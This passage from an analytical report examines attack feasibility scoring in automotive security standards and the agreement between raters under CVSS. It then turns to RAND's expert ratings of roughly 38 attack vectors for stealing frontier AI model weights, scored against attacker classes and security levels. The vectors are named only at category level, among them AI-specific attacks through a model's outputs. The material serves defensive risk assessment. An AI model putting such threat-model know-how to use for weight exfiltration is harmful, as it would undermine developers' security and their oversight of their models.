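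A total of 14 is the lowest that counts as medium. If the window of opportunity were unlimited instead of easy, the total would be 13 and the feasibility high. The elapsed-time dispute matters less here, because an attack lasting several days would add one point on the scale in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, and 15 is also medium.

The low scores for skill and knowledge describe a thief who already has the device. Whoever built the first device needed more of both, and probably more time. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* notes that the guidance for certifying smart cards gives one score for working out an attack and another for repeating it on a new target. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't separate the two, so the analyst has to decide which attacker the score describes. Pickford and colleagues also explain the elapsed-time column as the time since an attack was published, which differs from EVITA's definition.

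For comparison, they give a total of 31 to another of the ten attacks, which disrupts a control unit electrically while it starts up. This attack takes an expert, confidential knowledge, bespoke equipment and a difficult window of opportunity, so its feasibility is very low.

### A measure of effort

The five factors come from ISO/IEC 18045, a handbook for laboratories that evaluate the security of computer products under the Common Criteria scheme. Smart cards, smart meters and the digital tachographs in lorries go through such evaluations. EVITA adapted the handbook's score for vehicles, and ISO/SAE 21434 later drew on the handbook too.

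EVITA has five classes of attack potential: basic (0 to 9), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more). The automotive standard merges the two lowest into "high feasibility", which is why that band is so wide.

A fourth edition of the handbook, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026. It revises the terminology and the evaluators' tasks, and aligns the text with changes to the Common Criteria standards. It does not automatically change how carmakers score attacks, because the final draft of ISO/SAE 21434 lists only one document it depends on, the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262-3. Annex G therefore keeps its own numbers until somebody revises it.

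The score measures what an attack requires, whoever the attacker is. An attack that needs bespoke equipment gets 7 points for that requirement, even if a likely attacker could make the equipment in an afternoon or nobody has a motive to attempt the attack. To judge whether a particular group could carry out the attack, the analyst must separately compare its requirements with the group's resources. An attack with a very low feasibility rating therefore has demanding requirements, but it may still be likely if the attacker is well funded.

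The window of opportunity is a partial exception, because access depends on who the attacker is. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* rates the window as unlimited (0 points) for the car's owner and difficult (10 points) for a stranger who would have to remove and replace a part unnoticed. The same technical step can therefore have two scores, so the analyst has to state what access the attacker starts with before scoring the path.

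Measuring the effort an attack needs has some advantages over estimating its probability. An analyst can estimate from past failures how often a part will wear out, but a deliberate attacker chooses when and how to act. As itemis puts it, "attackers don't roll dice". Claims about effort are also easier to check, because an analyst can ask what equipment the attack would need and who sells it. However, the ratings cannot be used in the probability formulas for attack trees, because "medium" is a position on a scale and cannot be meaningfully multiplied.

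A score can also go out of date. Once somebody publishes an attack or sells a tool for it, the next attacker needs less time and skill. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, equipment that disturbs a chip's power supply now starts at tens of dollars. Under the standard, the manufacturer therefore continues to monitor new information and reassess weaknesses after the first assessment.

### Combining steps and alternatives

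The rating applies to a whole attack path, so an analyst who has scored separate steps in a tree needs rules for combining the scores. When several alternative paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario in the standard's example receives the highest feasibility rating among them. Schneier used the same logic when he took the cheapest branch at an OR node.

Published methods differ on steps that the attacker must combine. EVITA has one rule for each kind of node:

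- OR: take the highest feasibility among the branches.
- AND: take the lowest feasibility among the branches.

EVITA rates feasibility from 5 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Abouelnaga and Jakobs apply the rules to an attack tree for manipulating road speed limits. One of the attacker's objectives is to slow other vehicles with false limits, using three methods. Impersonating the authority that sets the limits rates 2, influencing the roadside equipment rates 5, and taking control of roadside units rates 1. An attacker who can choose any of the three would take the easiest, so the objective rates 5. If the attacker needed all three, the objective would rate 1, the same as the hardest method.

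Yang and colleagues use a similar rule in their automated system. A path is as hard as its hardest step, and the root takes the score of the most feasible path. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), published before the final standard, treats each factor separately. If one step needs an expert and another needs someone proficient, the path needs an expert. The itemis glossary entry instead describes efforts as adding up at an AND node, but gives no formula.

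These rules can give very different results. Suppose an attacker must complete both steps of a two-step path. One step requires an expert (6) and confidential information (7), and the other requires an expert (6) and bespoke equipment (7). All other factors score 0, so each step totals 13.

| Rule | Calculation | Rating of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest step | the larger of 13 and 13 = 13 | High |
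| Hardest grade for each factor | 6 + 7 + 7 = 20 | Low |
| Sum of the steps' totals | 13 + 13 = 26 | Very low |

Adding the totals counts the expert twice, although one person could do both steps. This is the same mistake as counting a shared step twice in a cost calculation. The hardest-step rule undercounts, because it ignores that the attacker needs both the information and the equipment. Taking the hardest grade for each factor avoids both problems and seems the best of the three for skill, knowledge and equipment.

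The rule works badly for time. If a path has two four-month steps, each falls in the band of up to six months, so the rule gives the path 4 points. But if the attacker has to do them one after the other, they take eight months, which is worth 10 points. An analyst can avoid this problem by using the tree only to find the paths, then scoring each complete path directly.

EVITA's rules take only the largest or smallest value, so steps shared between branches cause no errors, as with minimum skill. This makes the rules safe to use on a tree in which many branches need the same credential. However, they also ignore how much work accumulates along a path, so a path with ten steps of medium feasibility gets the same rating as a path with one such step.

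Whichever rule an analyst chooses, a step that appears in several paths needs the same score in all of them. According to itemis, keeping the scores consistent by hand in a spreadsheet quickly becomes unmanageable. The company has an interest in saying so, but the problem is real for any large tree.

### Risk value and treatment

The analyst then combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Companies can use their own formula or a matrix of impact against feasibility. In the standard's example matrix, a path with very low feasibility has a risk value of 1 if the impact is moderate or major, and 2 if it is severe. For a major impact, the value rises from 1 at very low feasibility to 4 at high feasibility. The copied car key has a major impact, so its risk value would rise to 4 if its feasibility score were one point lower. If a threat scenario leads to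 several damage scenarios, each has its own risk value.

The manufacturer then decides how to treat the risk. For example, it can avoid the risk by removing the component or activity that causes it, or reduce the risk by adding or strengthening protections.

If the manufacturer shares a risk, or retains it based on certain assumptions, it has to record its reasons in a "cybersecurity claim". An outside reviewer can use these claims to see which risks the manufacturer knew about and chose to accept.

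### Setting a target: PAS 8475

A decision to reduce a risk leaves open how strong the new protections should be. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS*, describes this as the reason for targeted attack feasibility (TAF), which the standard's developers had considered for ISO/SAE 21434 but postponed for lack of time. TAF is the feasibility rating that an attack path should have once the protections are in place. There are three levels:

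- TAF 1: medium feasibility
- TAF 2: low feasibility
- TAF 3: very low feasibility

A higher TAF number therefore requires a stronger defence. If a manufacturer set TAF 2 for the copied car key, the new protections would have to raise the attack's score from 14 to at least 20.

The idea is mainly for contracts between carmakers and suppliers. Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* gives the example of a customer who orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer specifies TAF 1 for its communication pathway. The supplier can then choose its own protections, and the customer does not have to reveal how the rest of the system works. The target is only as reliable as the score it is based on, so both companies also need to agree on the elapsed-time scale and a rule for combining steps.

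A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) determines how broadly and deeply engineers carry out their security activities (Wooderson, 2025, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*). It does not set the strength of the protections. Engineers may test a weak protection very thoroughly or a strong one very little, so a customer might want to specify both rigour and strength.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes four CALs in an annex, and the new document reduces them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. The analyst assigns a CAL to each security goal based on the impact and the attack vector. Lightman explains that the CAL should depend on stable factors because risk can change. Each requirement has the same CAL as the goal it supports, and engineers develop each component to the highest CAL among its requirements.

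In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2026) proposes using the levels to decide who may assess the finished work. At CAL1, an assessment would be optional. At CAL2, the assessor could not report to the same direct superior as the people who did the work. At CAL3, the assessor would have to be independent of the department that did the work in management, resources and the authority to approve a release. Wooderson acknowledges that it is difficult to define each level in a way that suits every company in the supply chain, from chip designers to carmakers.

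Both concepts belong to ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a Publicly Available Specification, which is a temporary kind of standard. Its publication has slipped repeatedly. Krzeszewski expected it in October 2025, and Wooderson's 2025 presentation gave the first quarter of 2026. The listing from DIN, the German standards body, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475 Road vehicles* (2026), shows a draft dated July 2026, and *Automotive Hardware Attacks* still described it as "under publication" in October 2026. TAF will be in an informative annex, so no company will have to use it. Krzeszewski expected work on a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 to begin in 2026 and take at least three years.

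## Tests of the ratings: do schemes and raters agree?

A carmaker that writes a targeted attack feasibility into a contract relies on the supplier to rate the same attack path the same way as it does. Two companies can reach different ratings because they use different schemes, or because their analysts judge an attack differently under the same scheme. Researchers have compared schemes and tested how consistently people score software flaws. There seems to be no published experiment in which several analysts independently score the same vehicle attack using attack potential.

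### Two schemes, 256 combinations

HEAVENS, the automotive method that leaves out elapsed time, scores each of the other four factors from 0 to 3 and adds them up. Röttgermann and colleagues wanted to know whether companies that already use it could get results comparable to attack potential. Four factors with four grades each give 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and they report how the two ratings compared for all of them:

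| HEAVENS rating compared with attack potential | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same feasibility | 189 | 74% |
| One grade higher | 55 | 21% |
| One grade lower | 12 | 5% |

They found no difference of more than one grade. They worry most about the 12 lower ratings, because a manufacturer that underestimates feasibility might leave out a protection it needs.

Two of their choices made agreement more likely. First, they set the missing elapsed-time score to half the sum of the other four scores. This excludes attacks that need rare skills but take only a day, which might happen in practice. Second, HEAVENS has five levels and attack potential has four, so they merged its two most feasible levels into "high", partly to bring the scales closer together.

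The reported counts also don't follow from the published rules. For example, an attack might need multiple experts and strictly confidential knowledge, but only standard equipment and unlimited access. It scores 3 + 3 = 6 under HEAVENS, which is medium. Under attack potential it scores 8 + 11 = 19, plus 9.5 for elapsed time, for a total of 28.5, which is very low, two grades away. Across all 256 combinations, the rules produce 150 very low ratings under attack potential and at most 35 under HEAVENS, so the schemes could agree on no more than 141. The calculation may have included a step that the paper doesn't describe.

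Even if the reported figures are right, they show only that the two schemes can be aligned. Nobody rated an actual attack, and the comparison assumes that an expert would choose the same grades under both schemes. Röttgermann and colleagues expect that experts will differ in practice, and they write that a numerical scheme cannot address these differences.

### One attack, four ratings

Analysts can also disagree while following one scheme correctly. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* scores an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a vehicle computer's check of its own software. The component stays the same throughout, and the attacker needs only public knowledge (0 points):

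| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to work out the attack, with unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower with unlimited access | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower with no right to touch the vehicle | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

If the impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4. On the other published elapsed-time scale, the first attacker's total would be 14, which is medium.

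The paper proposes rules to narrow the choice. Analysts would normally rate a follower, assume the widest access that any relevant attacker has, and give a component no credit for resisting attack until they have evidence that it does. In one example, a path to a protected key scores 8 (high feasibility) without evidence and 27 (very low) once the analyst has reviewed a summary of the supplier's tests. The rules would remove some discretion, but the paper leaves a trial with independent teams of analysts to future work.

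A single assumption can affect several factors. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes an attack on lane keeping that no longer requires prior knowledge of the system. Removing that requirement lowers the attack's score by 13 points to 8 and raises its feasibility from low to high. Knowledge is worth at most 11 points, so the requirement must also have raised the score for at least one other factor. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the attacker needs this knowledge would therefore overstate the total by more than the knowledge points alone. The paper gives this attack and four cruder ones the maximum risk value of 5, because all five have severe impact and high feasibility. Even perfect agreement among raters on those values would not show which attack is hardest to detect.

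Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, describe a supplier's first months with the standard and discuss its limits for producing realistic and consistent feasibility ratings. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, they report that attack potential gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. This is useful testimony from practitioners, but it doesn't measure how often analysts disagree or by how much.

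### How much depends on expert opinion

Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies*, narrowed 3,929 search results to 23 publications on methods for connected and automated vehicles. Twelve of the 19 methods they compared list expert knowledge as a source of scores. Others rely on standards such as ISO/IEC 18045, which still leave an analyst to choose the grades. The researchers warn that experts may be overconfident or underconfident and that the methods don't measure the experts' confidence, but they don't test how much this distorts the results.

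Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that six of the seven steps they examined in the standard's procedure depend on expert opinion. They propose an "objectivity index", which is the average of four scores from 0 to 1:

- how certain the experts are;
- whether more than one group of experts reviewed the analysis;
- whether they used measurable criteria or automated tools;
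- whether their affiliations might bias them.

The experts assign these scores themselves, so an overconfident team can give itself a high index. The paper treats the index as a third dimension of risk, alongside impact and feasibility, and gives priority to severe, easy attacks with a high index. An attack that the experts understand poorly would therefore move down the list, although poor understanding might be a good reason to investigate it. Recording confidence still helps readers tell a guess from a well-supported rating, but the index doesn't measure whether another team would agree.

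### Several people score the same flaw

The best evidence on disagreement between raters concerns CVSS, the scale for rating software flaws. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users. Each scored four of eight known flaws from written descriptions. The analysis of agreement covered three of the eight inputs to the score: the attack vector, whether the attack requires another person to act (user interaction), and whether the flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component (scope).

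The study used Finn's coefficient to measure agreement. The coefficient compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random choices would produce. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the ratings vary as much as random ones.

| Input | Flaw | Approximate split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
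| Attack vector | Interception of an app's traffic | 60% network, 30% adjacent | 0.75 |
| User interaction | Malicious script in a link | 76% required | 0.25 |
| User interaction | Malicious script stored on a website | 58% required | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five flaws | 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The ratings behind the coefficient of 0.75 are split similarly to those behind the other, much lower coefficients. This one is higher because Finn's coefficient treats "network" and "adjacent" as neighbouring values and so counts disagreement between them as small.

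The split over Chrome would matter a great deal in a TARA. Under the attack-vector approach, about 70% of participants' answers would translate to a high feasibility rating for the flaw and 30% to a low one. Two participants picked at random would disagree about 42% of the time.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had rated before, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different severity band, some up and some down. Much of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from individuals rating the same flaw inconsistently.

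Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often participants' scores matched the official guidance. People who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. Personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation, and Wunder and colleagues suspect that unclear definitions cause more of the mismatches than unskilled raters do.

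These figures probably overstate the disagreement in finished assessments. The researchers chose inputs because experienced users had called them problematic, and participants worked alone, whereas colleagues often review scores at work. However, an earlier survey that mostly used randomly selected flaws also found substantial disagreement. As Wunder and colleagues report, Holm and Afridi had 384 people score flaws with an older version of CVSS in 2015, and 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

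A more recent experiment found much closer agreement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, asked eight people from universities and industry to apply a rubric that adds ten factors to those of CVSS 4.0. They practised on two examples first. Software then converted their answers into severity bands, and 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same band as the original analyst's. Pairs of raters agreed on the band about 92% of the time (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%).

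Practice examples and a detailed rubric may well have helped the raters agree, but so did comparing only broad bands, since two people can answer several questions differently and still reach the same band. The 92% figure is also not corrected for chance, and if most threats belong in one band, raters will often agree without much skill. The experiment shows that a small group can reproduce a set of ratings after some preparation, which is encouraging for a team that writes its definitions down.

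Combining several opinions may also help. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts in seven groups ranked the same set of attacks. Individual opinions varied widely, and some groups agreed internally much more than others, but averaging made the rankings more consistent. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share.

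### Ratings and real attacks

Raters can agree and all be wrong, so a stronger test would be to record feasibility ratings in advance and then check which attacks happened. No such study of attack potential seems to exist. The closest evidence is retrospective and covers attacks that people already knew were possible.

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) argues that the standard's feasibility models come from information technology, where remote attacks matter most, and fit some vehicle components badly. For example, owners pay to have an engine's control unit reprogrammed to gain power or save money. The attack-vector approach rates this as low feasibility because it requires physical access, yet an industry report describes it as frequent. Physical access is easy for owners, who have the car at home and can take as long as necessary.

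The PSP framework from Oberti and colleagues searches Twitter for posts about tampering, measures how much attention they attract, and uses the result to adjust the weight of each attack vector. It ranked physical attacks highest for this case when it used posts from all years, but ranked local attacks through the car's diagnostic port highest when it used only recent posts. Oberti and colleagues take this as a sign that the method detects changing habits, but the rating therefore also depends on the dates the analyst selects.

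The engine example is good evidence against rating feasibility by distance alone. It is much weaker evidence against the attack potential method, which can rate the owner's window of opportunity as unlimited. Frequency is also a poor substitute for feasibility, because it depends on how many people want to carry out the attack as well as how hard it is. Social media would be even less useful for rating weight theft, since an intelligence service has no reason to publicize its attacks.

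The ten published hardware attacks examined in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* support the same conclusion. All ten succeeded, although both the attack-vector approach and the CVSS formula rate their feasibility as very low because they are physical attacks. Researchers carried them out on equipment they already had, so the results don't show how often criminals carry out such attacks. Because the sample includes only successful attacks, it also can't show whether the schemes make the opposite error of rating an attack as easy when every attempt fails.

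Penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, is another check. Yang and colleagues used their automated system in four vehicle security projects and confirmed 11 of its attack paths this way. Carmakers and suppliers then fixed the weaknesses. This is strong evidence that those paths were real, but the tests did not show whether paths rated high took less effort than paths rated low.

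### Ranking within a team and comparing companies

Ratings do not need to be as accurate for ranking attack paths within one team as for comparing them between companies. If an analyst is consistently too strict, every score shifts in the same direction and the order stays mostly the same. Inconsistent scoring distorts the order more, and the repeated CVSS ratings suggest that even one person often scores inconsistently. A ranking is therefore easier to defend if the same people score all the paths at about the same time, with written definitions and a stated attacker. Small differences in score are unreliable, particularly near the boundary between two grades.

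Analysts can compare some attack paths without using the point values. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* defines one path as "dominating" another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more of any of the five factors. For example, if an attacker can read a key through an open port, a laboratory attack on the same key that takes more time, skill and equipment adds no risk until someone closes the port. This ordering holds whichever elapsed-time scale the analyst uses. However, it often can't rank two paths, because one may take longer while the other needs rarer skills. Analysts also still have to agree on the grades.

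Comparing ratings between organisations has much weaker support. Two companies would need to use the same scale, the same rule for combining steps and the same assumptions about the attacker. They could also score some shared examples to see whether their analysts agree. Without that groundwork, if two AI developers both rated the feasibility of a path to their weights as "low", an outsider could not conclude that their defences were equally strong.

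## Expert judgement: RAND's list of ways to steal weights

The most detailed public ratings of weight theft are based on expert opinion and use none of the automotive schemes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 kinds of attack and estimates how likely each is to succeed for five classes of attacker. A second RAND report, published in July 2026, builds on its categories and uses the same classes of attacker.

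Both reports call a kind of attack an "attack vector". In the automotive attack-vector approach, the term describes only how remotely someone can launch an attack. A RAND vector can be anything from misusing a password to bribing an employee.

### How an attack got onto the list

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and another four had worked at such companies before. Six were information security specialists in government national security jobs, six came from the security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. The panel therefore knew AI companies well, but only the six in government held the kind of job where people are most likely to hear about state attacks that never become public.

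The researchers collected possible attacks from the literature and the interviews, then looked for evidence that each had worked against a real digital system. An attack had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- there was public evidence that somebody had carried it out successfully;
- most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, as with several attacks specific to AI;
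- several experts testified that it had happened but that the evidence was not public, as with a few advanced attacks by states.

An appendix gives hundreds of real examples from digital systems in general. They are good evidence that these kinds of attack work somewhere, but weaker evidence that they would work against frontier AI developers. Outsiders can't check the third condition, but without it the list would leave out some of the attacks that matter most in defending against a state.

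Nevo and colleagues describe the total as "approximately 38" and assume there are other attacks that security experts don't yet know about. An attack tree based on the list would omit those attacks too.

### The nine categories

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- **Running unauthorized code (4 vectors):** using flaws in software to make the developer's computers follow the attacker's commands.
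- **Compromising existing credentials (4):** obtaining or misusing passwords and keys that belong to legitimate users.
- **Undermining the access control system (4):** defeating the mechanism that decides who may see what.
- **Bypassing the primary security system (3):** finding a less protected way to the same data, such as a forgotten copy.
- **AI-specific attacks (5):** going through machine learning software or through the model's own answers.
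- **Nontrivial access to data or networks (3):** reaching information that seemed out of reach, for example through signals that equipment gives off.
- **Unauthorized physical access (7):** anything from tampering with a device to a military takeover of the site.
- **Supply chain attacks (3):** going through other companies' products, code or services.
- **Human intelligence (5):** working through people or through pressure on the organisation.

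Only the first five categories are mainly about computers, so an analyst who started from a catalogue of software flaws would miss most of the 18 vectors in the other categories.

### Five classes of attacker, five grades of defence

An operational capacity (OC) describes the resources behind one operation:

| Class | Example | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
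| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic effort | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
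| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state institution | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The same organisation can appear in several classes. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that those states consider most important. An experienced hacker who attacks at random counts as OC1. A developer using the classes therefore has to judge how much an attacker would spend on stealing its weights in particular.

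Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in the lower classes can. Nevo and colleagues call this a simplification, because real attackers differ in several ways at once. They put insiders and crime syndicates together in OC3 because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

A security level (SL) is a grade of defence meant to stop attackers whose operational capacity has the same number. The definitions become more cautious towards the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard state operations. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

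Nevo and colleagues describe a benchmark for each level, the minimum measures they estimate a system needs. SL1 includes multifactor authentication and other standard practices. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, even authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder. The researchers considered it infeasible in 2024 to defend models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and put in place.

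### What a score means

Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Attack potential adds up the effort an attack needs, whereas this score estimates a chance of success. Each point covers a band of 20 percentage points:

| Score | Chance that one operation succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20% to 40% |
| 3 | 40% to 60% |
| 4 | 60% to 80% |
| 5 | More than 80% |

The target is an average technology company with commercially available security, equivalent to SL1. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company has that defence. For each vector, they scored the most capable attacker in each class, which in OC3 might be an insider for one vector and a crime syndicate for another.

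An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards stealing the weights, even if several more steps remain. Breaking into an office computer, for example, counts only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of losing the weights.

Three vectors score 3 for amateurs (OC1), so an amateur has roughly an even chance of making progress with each of them against a company at SL1. This is compatible with SL1's definition as the level that will probably stop amateurs, because each score measures progress with one vector and the security level concerns the whole operation.

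The lowest band is also wide. Operations with a 1% and a 20% chance of success both score 1, but over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 5% for the first and 67% for the second. Nevo and colleagues treat a vector as feasible only if it scores above 1, and they place a defence against a vector at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1. A developer that expects repeated attempts might want some of those defences earlier.

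### How the experts settled on the scores

Experts first gave their own estimates of the scores, then commented on the tentative results, and finally discussed them together at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and Nevo and colleagues encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong.

This was a sensible use of busy people's time, but it makes agreement hard to judge. An expert who left a score unchanged may have agreed with it or known nothing about it. Seeing the tentative scores may also have shifted later estimates towards them.

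Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final score is a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. Nevo and colleagues disregarded any estimate that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times. This check can only correct scores that are too low, because a known attack proves that "infeasible" is wrong but no record of failures can show that a high score is too high.

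The published table gives one number per cell and doesn't show how many experts contributed or how much they disagreed. A score of 3 could mean that everyone put the chance near 50%, or that half the experts thought the attack would almost certainly work and half thought it would almost certainly fail. The studies of CVSS reported how much their raters disagreed, so readers could see which inputs were unreliable, which isn't possible with these scores.

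### The pattern in the scores

Counting the cells in the table gives this distribution:

| Score | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

For the most capable states, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5 and another nine score 4. Amateurs score 1 on 28 of them.

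The number of vectors scoring 4 or 5 rises most between OC2 and OC3, from 2 to 13. Part of this rise is because OC3 includes both insiders and syndicates, and each vector takes the score of whichever is better at it. A single OC3 attacker is therefore unlikely to match the whole column.

The range of scores differs between categories:

| Category | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
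| Running unauthorized code | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
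| Supply chain attacks | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | 1 | 1 | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

Compromising credentials is the only category in which no vector scores 1 for any attacker, so it gives a weak attacker the best chance of success. Undermining the access control system is the only category in which no vector scores 5, even for OC5. The experts judged it easier to misuse legitimate credentials than to defeat the system that checks them. The contrast between weak and strong attackers is sharpest for human intelligence, where every vector scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 5 for OC5.

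Nevo and colleagues write that eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, though their table contains nine. The extra one may be military takeover, which scores 1 up to OC4 and 2 for OC5. Their summary gives a third figure, "about a dozen", for vectors that are likely infeasible for anyone but a state. The differences are small, but the table is the best source for a quoted number.

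### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' opinions varied relatively little on the four categories that belong to ordinary computer security: running code, compromising credentials, undermining access control and bypassing it. They varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data or networks. The experts also disagreed about two individual vectors, side channels and ready access to a large stock of software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about.

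The experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. Most agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

The scores are therefore least certain where a frontier developer needs them most. Of the 20 vectors that score 5 for OC5, ten belong to the four categories with the widest disagreement. A score near the top of the scale limits how far apart the experts' estimates can have been, since a few low ones would have pulled it down, but the mid-scale OC4 scores are harder to trust.

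Nevo and colleagues think the scores are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because attackers keep developing new methods. The scores also assume that the attacker is a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A developer whose own government uses its powers against companies at home would find its weights much harder to protect.

The scores describe what was feasible in 2024. The researchers marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: all five AI-specific attacks and two that involve credentials. An analyst who used those scores now, more than two years later, would need a reason to believe they still hold.

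### A set of leaves without a tree

The vectors in RAND's list resemble the leaves of an attack tree, but the nine headings above them are categories rather than subgoals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept the headings for the 2026 report, explain that some group vectors by target, some by method and some by the access an attacker needs. The headings help readers find an entry, but an attacker who completes one vector under a heading hasn't necessarily achieved anything that the heading describes.

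There are no AND or OR nodes either. Nevo and colleagues write that, in most cases, being vulnerable to just one vector can compromise an organisation's security, which suggests one large OR node. But they also count an attack as successful when it is only one step of many, and representing that would need AND nodes. They acknowledge that the analysis leaves out how attackers combine vectors, and that these combinations influenced the security levels only indirectly, through the experts' recommendations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more explicit, calling vectors "individual techniques, not complete operations" and noting that a real campaign will typically chain several.

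Mauw and Oostdijk proved that an analyst can flatten any attack tree into a list of complete attacks. But many entries in RAND's list are only parts of attacks, so an analyst could not build a tree from it without specifying which parts belong together and in what order. Some entries would not be leaves, because an attacker can expand existing access only after an earlier step.

RAND's scores would also cause errors in an attack tree, because each score already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out any attacks that must come first. Suppose a first step has a 50% chance of success, and a second step has an 80% chance once the first is complete. The chance of completing both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Under RAND's definition, the second step would get 40%, because its score includes the first step. An analyst who multiplied the two estimates at an AND node would get 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, half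 the correct answer.

The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to use the method if stealing the weights required it, given its cost and risk. Schneier's safe example kept the chance that an attacker tries a method separate from the chance that it works. RAND's scores combine them, so a low score might mean that an attack is hard or that a sensible attacker would avoid it. Military takeover probably scores low for OC5 at least partly because of its consequences. A developer can't tell from the score which explanation applies, and each would call for a different response.

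These are not defects for the list's original purpose of helping developers and policymakers decide which defences each level needs. But they make the names of the vectors safer to reuse in an attack tree than the scores.

### A second list, and a different way of scoring

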